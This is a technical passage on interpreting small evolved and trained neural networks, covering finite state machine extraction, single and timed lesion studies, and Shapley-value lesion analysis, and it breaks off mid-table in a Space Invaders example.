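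A run of up foods shows why the circuit needs this memory. The agent opens its mouth each time in environment A and keeps it closed each time in B, and it receives positive reinforcement in both. The inputs are the same, but the actions must differ for as long as the run lasts. The circuit therefore needs two stable responses to the same input, which means an echo index of at least 2.

### From clusters to a machine

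The random delays make every trial slightly different, so a plot of many complete paths would be hard to read. Phattanasri and colleagues sampled the circuit's state only at the end of each smell and reinforcement signal. Over many trials, the samples fell into eight fairly distinct clusters. They labelled each cluster with a letter for the environment and a number for the signal that had just ended: 1 for positive reinforcement, 2 for the down smell, 3 for the up smell and 4 for negative reinforcement. The finite state machine has these clusters as its states and the paths between them as its transitions.

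| State | Mouth | After up smell | After down smell | After positive reinforcement | After negative reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 or A4 | Not scored | A3 | A2 | – | – |
| A2 | Closed | – | – | A1 | B4 |
| A3 | Open | – | – | A1 | B4 |
| B1 or B4 | Not scored | B3 | B2 | – | – |
| B2 | Open | – | – | B1 | A4 |
| B3 | Closed | – | – | B1 | A4 |

Suppose the agent meets three up foods in a row, and the environment changes from A to B after the first. The machine starts in A1. The first smell takes it to A3 and the mouth opens. This is correct, so positive reinforcement returns the machine to A1. The circuit's state stays close to the right-hand attractors throughout.

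The second smell leads to A3 again and the mouth opens, but this is now a mistake. Negative reinforcement takes the machine to B4. In the circuit, it pulls the state towards the upper left of the plot, so that the state is in the left-hand basin when the signal ends. The third smell therefore acts on a different state and causes a different transient, during which the mouth is closed. The machine is now in B3, and positive reinforcement takes it to B1.

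The number of states is partly the analyst's choice. Cluster A4, for example, consists of two smaller groups, one for agents arriving from B2 and one for those arriving from B3. Treating the two groups as separate states would produce a larger machine that describes the circuit more closely.

### What the machine leaves out

The finite state machine does not represent how long a signal lasts. In its table, negative reinforcement always switches the machine to the other environment. The circuit switches in both directions only because the signal stops after 10 time units, while states with different histories are still apart. The circuit has only one attractor during negative reinforcement, so if the signal lasted long enough, the state would end up there whichever environment the agent had come from. The state would then enter the same basin every time the signal ended, and one of the two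 switches would fail.

The down smell also has only one attractor. The machine keeps A2 and B2 separate, but a long enough down smell would merge them in the circuit and erase its memory of the environment.

Phattanasri and colleagues warned that the machine is not equivalent to the circuit. The circuit often doesn't reach an attractor before the input changes, and a cluster need not contain one. A cluster shows only where the state usually is when it is sampled, and the circuit may be able to hold some of these states for only a limited time. The team found that large changes to the delays did little harm. Lengthening the signals would be a harder test, because the circuit receives no input during a delay, and without input it has two attractors to hold its memory.

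The circuit also tolerates small disturbances to the sampled states, but the machine can't be used to predict the effect of larger ones. The table does not show how far A1 is from the border of its basin, or what would happen if a smell arrived during reinforcement.

### When clusters mislead

Kolen raised a more general objection to the clusters in *Fool's Gold*, a 1993 conference paper, which showed that nearby network states are not necessarily equivalent. He started a three-unit network from 1,000 states within a radius of 0.01. At first the network gave the same output for all of them. After 17 steps the outputs were no longer all the same, and after 50 steps the states had spread across the whole attractor. However finely an analyst divides the states of such a network, each group eventually splits. The extracted machine's transitions then appear random, although the network is deterministic.

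Extraction methods must still handle ambiguous transitions. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) picks the most common transition for each cluster and input, and splits states where the result would otherwise be ambiguous. Kolen's objection applies less to the food-learning circuit, because its portraits contain attractors that draw nearby states together. Near the border between two basins, however, a tiny difference in state can decide which environment the agent's behaviour will suit.

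Clusters can also appear without learning. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, gave a network random weights and fed it sequences from a simple artificial grammar. Its states clustered according to the most recent symbols, because each update brought states closer together, which weakened the effect of older input. The clusters matched the states of the grammar, which depend only on the last two symbols.

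The numbers in the labels A1 to B4 might therefore have emerged in a circuit that had never evolved, since they indicate only the last signal. The letters are stronger evidence because, in a run of up foods, A1 and B1 follow the same recent inputs, so fading traces of those inputs cannot distinguish them.

### The circuits or the task?

Phattanasri and colleagues found that all their successful circuits with fixed weights worked as finite state machines. The machines differed, but all reduced to the same minimal machine. In the table above, for example, A4 leads to the same states as A1, and B4 to the same states as B1, so merging them leaves six states. The extra states seem to result from transients that take one more trial to fade after the environment changes.

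The shared minimal machine mostly reflects the task. A circuit that acts correctly on every sequence must distinguish any two histories that require different actions later, and the minimal machine distinguishes only those histories. Two perfect circuits therefore have the same minimal machine, even if they work differently inside. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* cites a related 1996 proof by Casey that a recurrent network that robustly learns a language defined by a finite state machine must organize its states to correspond to that machine.

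Even the number of states, six, is partly a matter of convention. If the machine's action can depend on the current smell as well as on its state, two states are enough, one for each environment. Negative reinforcement switches the state, and positive reinforcement leaves it unchanged. Phattanasri and colleagues listed this strategy in their analysis of the task, before describing any circuit. Extracting the machine confirmed that evolution had found the strategy, but knowing the strategy is not enough to explain how three neurons carried it out.

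The differences between circuits appear in the machines before reduction. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, found similar differences in networks trained to tell whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. They treated every distinct network state as a state of the machine. Early in training, a network with 100 units had a separate state for each training sequence. Later, many of these states merged, and the network began to handle sequences far longer than the ten symbols of its training data. In all 103,460 pairs that merged, both states gave the same outputs for every possible future input.

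The final machine had many more than two states, but it reduced to the two-state machine for the task. Van Rossem and Saxe's theory explains the extra states by showing that equivalent states merge only under certain conditions, such as when they follow long enough sequences. They suggest that different animals may likewise learn different but equivalent versions of an algorithm. An analyst who compares only minimal machines would miss these differences.

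### Agreement and failure in trained networks

Most later work on extraction concerns trained networks that accept or reject sequences of symbols. Merrill and Tsilivis begin with a machine that memorizes a sample of sequences in a tree. They then merge two states if the network gives the same output and has nearly the same activity in both. The resulting machines matched the trained networks on all seven languages of a standard benchmark.

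Merrill and Tsilivis justify the method by saturation. If every neuron in a network of d neurons is at one of its two extremes, the network has at most 2^d states and is a finite state machine. Like the method of dynamical modules, this argument does not cover neurons that stay between their extremes.

Agreement is not always so good. On the same benchmark, *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) found that the accuracy of extracted machines varied with the type of network and the complexity of the language.

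*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes an algorithm that builds a machine by asking the network to classify chosen sequences. It then looks for a sequence on which the machine and the network disagree, and uses it to correct the machine. Some networks had perfect training and test scores, but the search found sequences they misclassified, which showed that they had not learned the intended rule. An analyst could use an extracted machine in the same way to choose unusual tests for an evolved circuit.

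The method cannot prove that the machine and the network agree on every sequence. Some extractions produced machines with more than 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues limited the extraction time or machine size and used the last machine the algorithm proposed.

Large machines are common for networks that control an agent. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, converted game-playing networks into machines and compared the full machines with their minimal versions:

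| Task | Full machine | Minimal machine |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 383 states, score 21 | 3 states, score 21 |
| Breakout | 2,479 states, score 404 | 8 states, score 404 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 states, score 204.9 | 19 states, score 147 |

In Pong and Breakout, the minimal machine played just as well but was not easy to understand. In Pong, a single state covered moments that look different to a person, so the team could not say what the state was for. In Lunar Lander, minimization lowered the score, although it is supposed to preserve the machine's behaviour. One possible reason is that a machine built from recorded runs lacks transitions for situations that never came up, and merging states fills these gaps with transitions that may be wrong.

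Danesh and colleagues also found that a machine's responses to its input can be unnecessary. One Pac-Man machine had 43 states in which its next move depended on the screen. When the team kept only one option in each, the machine played a fixed sequence of moves and still scored 3,060. The games were deterministic, so a fixed sequence could succeed every time.

A finite machine may not suit a task that requires the agent to remember a continuous quantity. Izquierdo, Harvey and Beer (2008), in *Associative learning on a continuum in evolved dynamical networks*, evolved CTRNNs with fixed weights to associate temperature with food. When the temperatures came from a discrete set, the best circuits again behaved like finite state machines. When the temperature could take any value in a range, they could not extract a finite machine and described the circuit with a continuous one instead.

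*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends automaton extraction to networks whose input can take infinitely many values. This may help when an agent should respond in the same way to many input values, but a finite number of states still cannot record exactly which temperature an agent has learned.

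## Removing one neuron or connection at a time

A finite state machine summarises what a circuit does without referring to any of its neurons. To find out what one neuron or connection contributes, analysts usually silence it and watch how the agent's behaviour changes. Neuroscientists have long studied brains this way. The method is much easier to use on a simulated agent, because the analyst can silence exactly one element, repeat the same trials, and then restore it.

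The analyst first scores the intact agent over a large set of trials. Then they set one neuron's output, or one connection's weight, to zero and run the agent again from the same starting positions. The agent moves and senses freely in both conditions, so the comparison includes whatever the loss does to its later input. If p_i is the intact agent's score on trial i and p′_i the lesioned agent's, the effect of the lesion is

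$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(p_i - p'_i)$$

Testing every element of the 14-neuron circle-catching agent would take 14 neuron lesions and 70 connection lesions. With so many tests, some differences will arise by chance, so the number of trials matters. For scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of p, the standard error over n independent trials is at most √(p(1 − p)/n).

### The neuron that Beer left out

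The neuron that Beer removed from his circle-catching agent, and then left out of his analysis, was interneuron 10. He chose it because of its wiring. It has a high threshold and inhibits itself. The outer four sensory neurons inhibit it strongly, the middle three excite it very weakly, and the only strong excitation comes from interneurons 8 and 12. He expected it to stay off under most conditions and to matter little. These are the agent's average scores with and without it:

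| | Intact | Without interneuron 10 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding diamonds | 99.38% | 99.18% | 0.20 |
| Catching circles | 95.08% | 88.77% | 6.31 |

Beer reports 1,000 trials. If each score is an average of that many independent trials, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.4 points for diamonds and 1.2 for circles. The drop for diamonds could be chance, but the drop for circles is real. A single score for both shapes would have fallen from 97.2% to 94.0% without showing that nearly all of the loss came from circles.

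Beer attributed the loss to a "small but crucial effect" that the neuron has at one point in the behaviour. The percentages are average scores, not shares of circles caught. Each circle trial scores 1 minus the final distance between agent and object. *Multifunctionality in embodied agents* (Candadai and Izquierdo, 2018) describes a version of the task in which any distance over 45 units counts as 45 and the result is scaled to between 0 and 1. On that scale, a drop of 6.31 points could mean that the agent finished every circle trial about 2.8 units further from the centre, which would hardly matter for an agent 30 units wide. It could also mean that the agent completely missed one circle in 16 that it would otherwise have caught exactly.

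The second reading is probably more accurate, because this agent tends either to centre an object or to move well away from it. If so, the intact agent misses about one circle in 20, and the agent without interneuron 10 misses about one in nine. More than half of the lesioned agent's misses would then be circles that the intact agent catches.

Leaving out interneuron 10 barely affects the explanation of a typical catch, but the explanation then doesn't cover how the agent catches the circles for which it needs that neuron. A plot of the lesioned agent's score against starting position would show which circles these are. The intact agent already does badly with circles from two ranges of starting positions, and the lesion may widen these ranges or create new ones.

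Interneuron 10 lies on the midline of the symmetrical network, so it sends equal signals to both motor neurons. It can't move the agent to one side by itself, but it can change how strongly or how long the agent responds to the other interneurons.

### Cutting a connection at a chosen moment

Later in the same analysis, Beer used a lesion to test an explanation of how the agent stops beneath a circle. Interneuron 9 drives the agent's left-to-right scans. In earlier scans, sensory neurons 5, 6 and 7 inhibit it, turning it off once the object has crossed into the right half of the agent's view. In the final scan, interneuron 9 turns off sooner. Beer noticed that interneuron 12, which strongly inhibits interneuron 9, becomes active as the object approaches the midline. He concluded that interneuron 12 ends the scan.

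If so, cutting the connection from 12 to 9 just as the object enters the zero-velocity region should let the object pass through. Beer made this cut in trials where a circle started on the agent's right. Interneuron 9 stayed active for about as long as in earlier scans, and the agent moved past the circle. It then avoided the circle much as it normally avoids a diamond, but one scan later.

This is stronger evidence than the scores for interneuron 10, because Beer had predicted which connection mattered, when it mattered and how the agent would fail. The result also counts against the idea that the sensory neurons alone ended the scan, since the cut would then have made no difference. Interneuron 12 also acts directly on the motor neurons, against the movement that interneuron 9 produces, but the cut left that route intact and the agent still did not stop. A useful control would be to cut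 a different input to interneuron 9 at the same moment, to check whether other disturbances at that time also make the agent miss.

A permanent cut of the same connection would have been much harder to interpret. When a circle starts on the right, the interneurons become active in the order 11, 12, 9, 8, 11, 9, 12. Interneuron 12 is active early in the trial, just before interneuron 9, as well as at the end, so a permanent cut could also change the earlier scan. The agent would then begin the final scan in a different position, with its neurons in different states. If it missed the circle, the analyst couldn't tell whether the cause was the loss of the final inhibition or the earlier changes.

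A permanent lesion shows how well the agent can do its task without a particular neuron or connection, while a timed lesion shows what that element contributes at one moment, in an agent that has behaved normally until then. An element could be vital at that moment, yet removing it permanently could have little effect if the agent then approaches the object in another way that also works.

The length of a timed lesion can matter as much as its timing. Consider again the self-exciting neuron with a self-connection of 20 and a bias of −10, resting in its upper state near 20. If the analyst cuts the self-connection, the state decays as

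$$y(t) = 20\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

The border between the neuron's two basins of attraction is at 10, which the state reaches after τ ln 2, or about 0.69τ. If the analyst restores the connection after 0.6τ, the state is still at 11 and climbs back to 20. After 0.8τ it has fallen to 9, and it continues down to the lower attractor even with the connection restored, so the stored bit is permanently lost. An analyst who tried only the shorter cut might conclude that the memory doesn't depend on the self-connection.

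### Single neurons in other evolved agents

Analysts sometimes leave a neuron out of their account without testing the effect of removing it. Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992), in *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers*, reduced the diagram of one Sussex visual controller from 15 units to 11 by inspecting its wiring and recorded activity. They could safely drop unit 0 because it had no outputs and so could not affect the wheels. They also dropped units that were inactive or served only the sense of touch. Leaving these out is safe only while the robot behaves as it did in the recordings, since a collision could activate some of them.

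The units' original labels were a poor guide to their function. Unit 2 had started as an input unit for a whisker, but in the evolved controller it was part of the visual pathway. Early in the robot's approach to the centre, strong visual input to unit 6 excited unit 2, which inhibited unit 12 and kept it inactive. An analyst who discarded unit 2 as a touch unit would have explained visual steering incorrectly, but lesioning unit 2 in the running robot should have exposed the mistake.

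In *Evolved Sensor Fusion and Dissociation in an Embodied Agent*, Bongard (2002) compared the effects of disabling sensors and hidden neurons in a simulated four-legged agent that had to walk to the source of a chemical. The agent had touch sensors in its feet, angle sensors in its shoulder and pelvic joints, and a chemical sensor at the tip of each of two antennae. Six hidden neurons linked the sensors to the motors. When Bongard suppressed both chemical sensors, the agent still walked forward but no longer headed for the source. It took very similar paths when he instead silenced hidden neuron 1 or 4. He suggested that these two neurons adjust the direction of a walk that the other four presumably produce.

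Bongard then ran the same tests on earlier networks from the same evolutionary run. In the best network of generation 15, losing a hidden neuron never had an effect like that of losing the chemical sensors. In generation 25, losing neuron 4 had a weakly similar effect. The clear effects of neurons 1 and 4 appeared only in the final network, after 50 generations. Bongard concluded that neuron 4 was the first to evolve a role in handling the chemical signals.

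A similar failure doesn't prove that a neuron carries the sensor's signal, however. Suppose a motor neuron with a bias of −6 receives a sensor signal S, between 0 and 1, through a weight of 4. It also receives a constant input of 4 from a neuron K that is always fully on:

| | Output when S = 0 | Output when S = 1 | Response to the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| K intact | σ(−2) = 0.12 | σ(2) = 0.88 | 0.76 |
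| K silenced | σ(−6) = 0.002 | σ(−2) = 0.12 | 0.12 |

Removing K shrinks the response to the sensor by about 85%, so the agent behaves almost as if it had lost the sensor. But K only keeps the motor neuron in the range where it can respond, and carries no information about S. Recording K during normal behaviour would show this, because its output never changes.

### Neurons that serve several tasks

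Assigning each neuron a single job is even harder when an agent has evolved for several tasks. Candadai and Izquierdo evolved agents to catch circles and avoid lines in one task and balance a pole in another, using the same seven-ray eye and no signal indicating the current task. Their best agent with two interneurons scored 95.8% on catching and avoiding and 95.4% on balancing. The smallest networks that could do either task alone also had two interneurons, so the agent must use both neurons for both tasks.

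This evidence comes from comparing networks of different sizes, not from lesions, but it suggests that silencing either interneuron would impair both balancing the pole and catching falling objects. An analyst who tested only one task might mistake the silenced cell for a specialised balancing or catching neuron.

A more precisely timed lesion would not necessarily help. The interneurons' activity was almost identical during one phase of catching, when the agent was tracking a circle along its first ray, and one phase of balancing, when it was keeping the pole moving around its third. The behaviour differed because the agent had reached these phases in different ways and was interacting with different objects. A lesion during these phases would therefore remove nearly the same activity in both tasks but disrupt a different behaviour in each.

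*Neural reuse in multifunctional neural networks for control tasks* (2020) lesioned single neurons in feed-forward networks that could balance a pendulum, balance a pole on a cart and control a one-legged walker. The networks performed the same tasks but differed in how much they reused neurons between them, so a lesion result from one successful network may not hold for another.

Conversely, similar neurons in similar positions can contribute to opposite outcomes, depending on small differences elsewhere in the network. In *Adaptability and Neural Reuse in Minimally Cognitive Agents*, Setzler and Izquierdo (2017) repeatedly switched an evolving population between catching circles while avoiding lines and doing the opposite. In some runs, the best agents for the two tasks had nearly identical networks and scanned objects in much the same way.

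### Lesions in a chip with a known design

Nobody knows in advance how an evolved controller works, so it is difficult to judge how much lesions help to explain it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying methods from neuroscience to a system that engineers already understand. They used a detailed simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a virtually identical version, in an Atari games console. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's "behaviours".

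They lesioned all 3,510 transistors of one type in the simulated chip, one at a time, by forcing each to stay on. After each lesion, they checked whether the system could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many, but this hardly affects the result. About 5% of the transistors seemed necessary for just one game. Some of them might be "Donkey Kong transistors" by the usual logic of lesion studies.

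Jonas and Kording called this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game. If Donkey Kong were the only tested game that used a certain instruction while starting up, disabling that instruction would stop only Donkey Kong, but an untested game that used it would fail too. The pattern of failures therefore depends on which games the experimenters chose. The test was also coarse, since a transistor counted as having no effect if its loss caused trouble only after the first frame.

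The study prompted replies soon after a draft appeared in 2016. Improbable Research's *How well scientists understand how to figure out how the brain works* (2016) quotes one titled "False functional inference". According to the website Noigroup, the cognitive neuroscientist Steve Fleming wrote this reply and pointed out that the lesioned parts were not responsible for the functions that failed.

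Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* asks whether it is reasonable to conclude that a transistor serves only one game when the chip's design assigns no transistors to particular programs. The games are separate programs that the chip reads from memory, whereas an evolved CTRNN's behaviour depends on its own weights, so one of its neurons really could serve only one task. The chip experiment shows that a lesion can have a selective effect even when the damaged part isn't specialised, but not that specialised parts are rare in other systems.

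The machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux, quoted by a reader on Slashdot, objected more broadly that the 6502 is about as different from a brain as it could be. Jonas and Kording accept that the differences are large. Brains are analogue and highly parallel, their cells have far more inputs than a transistor, and evolution produced them. But Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful in brains. An evolved CTRNN also differs from the chip in some of these ways. Its graded neurons may make up for small losses that would stop a digital circuit, but feedback between them makes the effect of a loss harder to trace.

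Lesions are more informative when the system has distinct parts for distinct functions. Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. All those with faulty video output have a damaged video card, so she concludes that the card is necessary for video. She has correctly identified the part responsible for video, but she still doesn't know how the card or the computer works.

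### From a drop in performance to a job

If an agent performs worse after an analyst silences a neuron and leaves the network's other parameters unchanged, the analyst can conclude that the neuron's normal output causally affected performance. This conclusion applies only to the network, body, environment, set of trials and silencing method used in the test.

When removing a neuron makes an agent fail at a task, the neuron may not perform that task itself. It may provide a constant input that other cells need, like K, or contribute to a more general function, like a transistor in an adder. Some of the drop in score may also come from the unfamiliar input that a lesioned agent receives. If the score doesn't change, the neuron may still have a function, because another neuron may take over or the trials may not include a situation in which the removed neuron matters.

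To identify what a neuron does, the analyst needs a more specific hypothesis and a test that could disprove it. Jonas and Kording argue that their lesions would have been more meaningful if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as the same calculation at every step. For an evolved agent, the equivalent might be to hold an object at one height or test a single scan. Jonas and Kording also describe a demanding standard, under which understanding part of a system means being able to replace it with an artificial component that turns the same inputs into the same outputs. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues came close to this when they replaced their command neuron with a simple random rule and the agent kept most of its fitness.

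## Removing many elements at once to measure contributions

Suppose two interneurons, A and B, are always fully on and excite the same motor neuron, each through a weight of 10. The motor neuron has a bias of −4. Its output is practically 1 with both interneurons intact, σ(6), or 0.998, with either one silenced, and σ(−4), or 0.02, with both silenced. An analyst who lesions one neuron at a time finds no loss and may conclude that neither matters. But the two are redundant, and the agent cannot move without at least one of them. Thompson met the same problem on his evolved chip, where he could clamp any one cell in the top left corner without a measurable loss, but not all of them together.

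Testing pairs would expose A and B, but it would miss a group of three interchangeable neurons. To catch every such group, the analyst would have to try every possible set of lesions. There are 2^n sets for n elements, so ten neurons have 1,024 and Beer's 14-neuron agent has 16,384. Even with all the results, the analyst would need a way to calculate each neuron's contribution from them. Eytan Ruppin and his colleagues, who had evolved the foraging agents with command neurons, developed two ways of doing this.

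### Predicting lesions not yet tried

The older approach assigns each neuron the number that best helps predict the agent's performance after new lesions. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues call this approach functional contribution analysis in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (2003). Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin published its predecessor, the performance prediction algorithm, in *Who Does What?* (2000).

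The algorithm describes each lesion experiment by a list m, with a 1 for every intact neuron and a 0 for every lesioned one, and by the resulting performance p_m as a share of the intact agent's. Each neuron i has a contribution c_i, which may be negative, and the sizes of all the contributions add up to 1. To predict the performance of a damaged network, the analyst adds up the contributions of its intact neurons, which gives m·c, and reads off the result on a curve f. This curve may bend, but it never falls as the sum rises. The best contributions and the best curve are those that minimize the average squared error over all 2^N sets of lesions:

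$$E = \frac{1}{2^N}\sum_{m}\big[f(m\cdot c) - p_m\big]^2$$

In practice the analyst measures only a sample of the sets and minimizes the error on those. The algorithm starts from random contributions, fits the best non-decreasing curve to the measured performances, and smooths it. It then keeps the curve fixed and adjusts the contributions, as if training a single artificial neuron with f as its response function. Finally, it rescales the contributions, fits a new curve, and repeats these steps until the error stops shrinking.

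The curve lets the method handle redundancy. If neurons A and B are each assigned a contribution of one half, a curve with f(0) = 0, f(½) = 1 and f(1) = 1 reproduces all four results (with the motor output rounded to 0 or 1). Adding up the losses from single lesions would instead predict no loss from removing both neurons.

Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin first tried the algorithm on a ten-neuron network that they had designed to mislead an analyst. Lesioning one neuron at a time did not reveal the importance of three neurons with redundant roles. Correlating each neuron's activity with performance also failed, because it gave a high rank to a neuron that had no influence. The algorithm identified the important neurons from 64 of the 1,024 possible sets of lesions. On 230 test sets, the correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.9978, and the mean prediction error was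 0.0007. If this is a squared error, as in the formula, a typical prediction was off by about 2.6% of the intact network's performance. The 64 training sets contained only light or very heavy damage, but the test sets also covered everything in between, so they checked the curve in a range with no training data.

They then tested three evolved foraging agents. On 100 test sets for each agent, the correlations were 0.9999, 0.9922 and 0.9967. These figures are impressive, but the test sets ranged from almost no damage to almost complete destruction. A method that could only tell light damage from heavy damage would still achieve a fairly high correlation, so the figures are weaker evidence of how well their method distinguishes one light lesion from another.

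The contributions also agreed with what the team already knew about these agents. The command neuron had a high value in all three. The motor neurons' values were near zero in the agent with a position sensor but substantial in the other two, whose memory of the last meal depends on feedback from the motor neurons. To measure this feedback, the team cut the motor neurons' connections to the rest of the network but let them keep driving the body. Otherwise every motor neuron would have looked essential because the agent could not move without it.

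The localization of a task measures how unevenly the neurons share it. It is the standard deviation of the neurons' contributions divided by its largest possible value, so it is 0 if all neurons contribute equally and 1 if a single neuron does everything. The three agents scored 0.56, 0.35 and 0.47. In a network of ten neurons, a localization of 0.56 corresponds to two or three neurons sharing the task equally while the rest do nothing, and 0.35 corresponds to nearly five.

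In the 2003 article, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues report that the contributions were stable and that the predictions were significantly better than those based on single lesions. They also applied the analysis to individual connections, which let them identify the functional backbone of a controller's wiring.

### Where one number per neuron fails

Because f never falls, it cannot describe some networks. For example, one neuron might push a robot's steering to the left while another pushes it equally hard to the right, and the robot might score 1 for driving straight and 0 for driving in circles. Removing either neuron alone makes the robot circle, so both must have positive contributions. This means f must predict that removing both is at least as bad as removing one, but with both removed the robot drives straight again. The best least-squares fit predicts a score of one third for all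 three damaged versions, whose true scores are 0, 0 and 1.

Ruppin (2001), in *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, reported that this kind of difficulty arose in practice. Single-unit contributions could not accurately describe some of the more complex evolved controllers, and precise predictions required extra contributions for certain combinations of units. In the steering example, the analyst could add a term that counts only when both neurons are intact. With −¼ for each neuron and +½ for the pair, the sum is 0 if both or neither are intact and −¼ if only one is, and a rising curve fits all four results exactly. But ten neurons have 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so someone has to decide which combinations to include.

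A second weakness is that different sets of contributions can predict performance equally well. For the redundant neurons A and B, contributions of 0.9 and 0.1 predict the effect of every lesion perfectly, as do contributions of 0.5 each, provided the curve rises from 0 to 1 before the sum reaches 0.1. The first set makes A look nine times as important as B, although the two neurons are identical.

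### The Shapley value

In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) instead used multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. The method is based on a game theory formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint undertaking among its participants. Here the participants are neurons or connections, and the proceeds are the agent's performance.

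Let v(S) be the performance when only the elements in the set S are intact. The analyst starts with every element lesioned and restores them one at a time in some order R. If S_i(R) is the set of elements that come before element i in that order, restoring i changes the performance by the difference in the brackets below. The Shapley value γ_i is the average of this change over all n! possible orders:

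$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

Neurons A and B can be restored in only two orders. In either order, restoring the first neuron raises the performance from 0 to 1, and restoring the second adds nothing. Each neuron adds 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so each has a Shapley value of one half.

The averaging may seem arbitrary, but it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

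- Elements that are interchangeable receive the same value (symmetry).
- An element that never changes the performance, whatever else is lesioned, receives zero (the null player condition).
- The values add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and the completely lesioned one (efficiency).
- If a performance measure is the sum of two others, each element's value is the sum of its values for those two (additivity).

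For A and B, symmetry and efficiency are enough to determine the values, which must be equal and add up to 1. This rules out 0.9 and 0.1. Less symmetrical networks also require additivity. Any table of lesion results is a weighted sum of simple tables in which performance is 1 if a particular group of elements is intact and 0 otherwise, so an element's value is the same weighted sum of its values in the simple tables. The other three axioms determine those values, giving each element in the group an equal share of the 1 and all other elements 0. For example, the table for "A or B is enough" equals the table for A, plus the table for B, minus the table for A and B together. Neuron A therefore gets 1 + 0 − ½, which is again one half.

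How convincing this is depends on the axioms. Symmetry and the null player condition are hard to object to, but efficiency is more of a choice. It requires the analyst to divide the whole performance among individual elements, even when that performance comes only from how they work together.

### Sampling the orders

Calculating the value exactly requires measuring performance under all 2^n sets of lesions, or about 10^30 sets for a network with 100 connections. An analyst can instead estimate it by drawing some orders at random, restoring the elements of a fully lesioned network one at a time in each order, and averaging the changes in performance that each element produces. Each order takes n steps and gives one measurement for every element, so 1,000 orders for the same network take about 100,000 lesion sets.

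The average is less precise when an element's effect varies more from one order to another. Neuron A adds either 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.05 after 100 orders and 0.016 after 1,000. A real agent's score also varies by chance between trials, so the error would be somewhat larger.

Random orders also detect redundancy well, because they include heavy damage as often as light damage. If a network has eleven interchangeable neurons, any one of which is enough, the first one restored in each order adds 1 and the others add nothing, so each neuron's importance shows in about one order in eleven. If the analyst instead measured one neuron by tossing a coin to decide whether to lesion each of the other ten, all ten would be lesioned only about once in 1,024 attempts.

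*Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) presented more efficient variants of the analysis and demonstrated them on foraging controllers with up to 100 elements.

### A second lesion that undoes the first

When elements are redundant, the importance of one shows only after the others are removed. The opposite can also happen, when one lesion ruins the agent's behaviour and a second restores it. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect, after experiments on cats in the 1960s.

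A small circuit is enough to produce it. Suppose an agent has two output neurons, "act" and "do nothing", and follows whichever has the higher output. The act neuron's output is 0.6. The do-nothing neuron receives an input of 1 and inhibits itself through a connection of strength −1. If its output x simply equals its state, then

$$\tau\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + 1 - x$$

and x settles at 0.5. That is less than 0.6, so the agent acts. Without the self-inhibition x rises to 1 and the agent freezes. Without the input x falls to 0, whether or not the self-inhibition is there, and the agent acts as normal.

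| Elements lesioned | Output of the do-nothing neuron | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 |
| Self-inhibition | 1 | 0 |
| Input | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |

Single lesions suggest that the self-inhibition is vital and the input irrelevant, but the Shapley values are +½ for the self-inhibition and −½ for the input. These are averages over the two orders in which the elements can be restored, starting from the last row, where both are missing. If the self-inhibition is restored first, neither step changes the performance. If the input is restored first, the performance falls from 1 to 0, and restoring the self-inhibition brings it back to 1, so the self-inhibition is useful only because the input is there. The two values sum to zero because the agent does just as well with neither element as with both.

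### Nineteen neurons playing Space Invaders

An evolved network contained almost exactly this circuit. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a controller for the arcade game Space Invaders, in which the player moves along the bottom of the screen, dodges shots and fires at descending aliens. A separate network compressed each frame of the game to six numbers, and the controller received the numbers for two frames so it could detect which way the shots were moving. Evolution could add and remove neurons and connections as well as change the connections' strengths. The resulting controller had 51 working connections and 19 neurons, of which 12 were inputs, six were outputs (one for each possible action) and only one lay between them.

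The network was not a strong player. Fakhar and Hilgetag chose it because it reached 1,300 points during evolution, but it averaged 337 in later games, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Its play did depend on its input, since its average fell to 175 when it received noise instead of the game, and to 129 when they shuffled its weights.

They lesioned all 19 neurons and all 51 connections one at a time, and let the network play 8,192 games after each lesion. To lesion a neuron, they disabled all its incoming and outgoing connections. They could not try every combination, because the connections alone allow more than 2 × 10^15, so they sampled 1,000 orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections. This took about 70,000 different sets of lesions. The two methods disagreed about the most important elements (the input neurons have negative labels, so "−4" is a name and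 not a value):

| Element | Effect when lesioned alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
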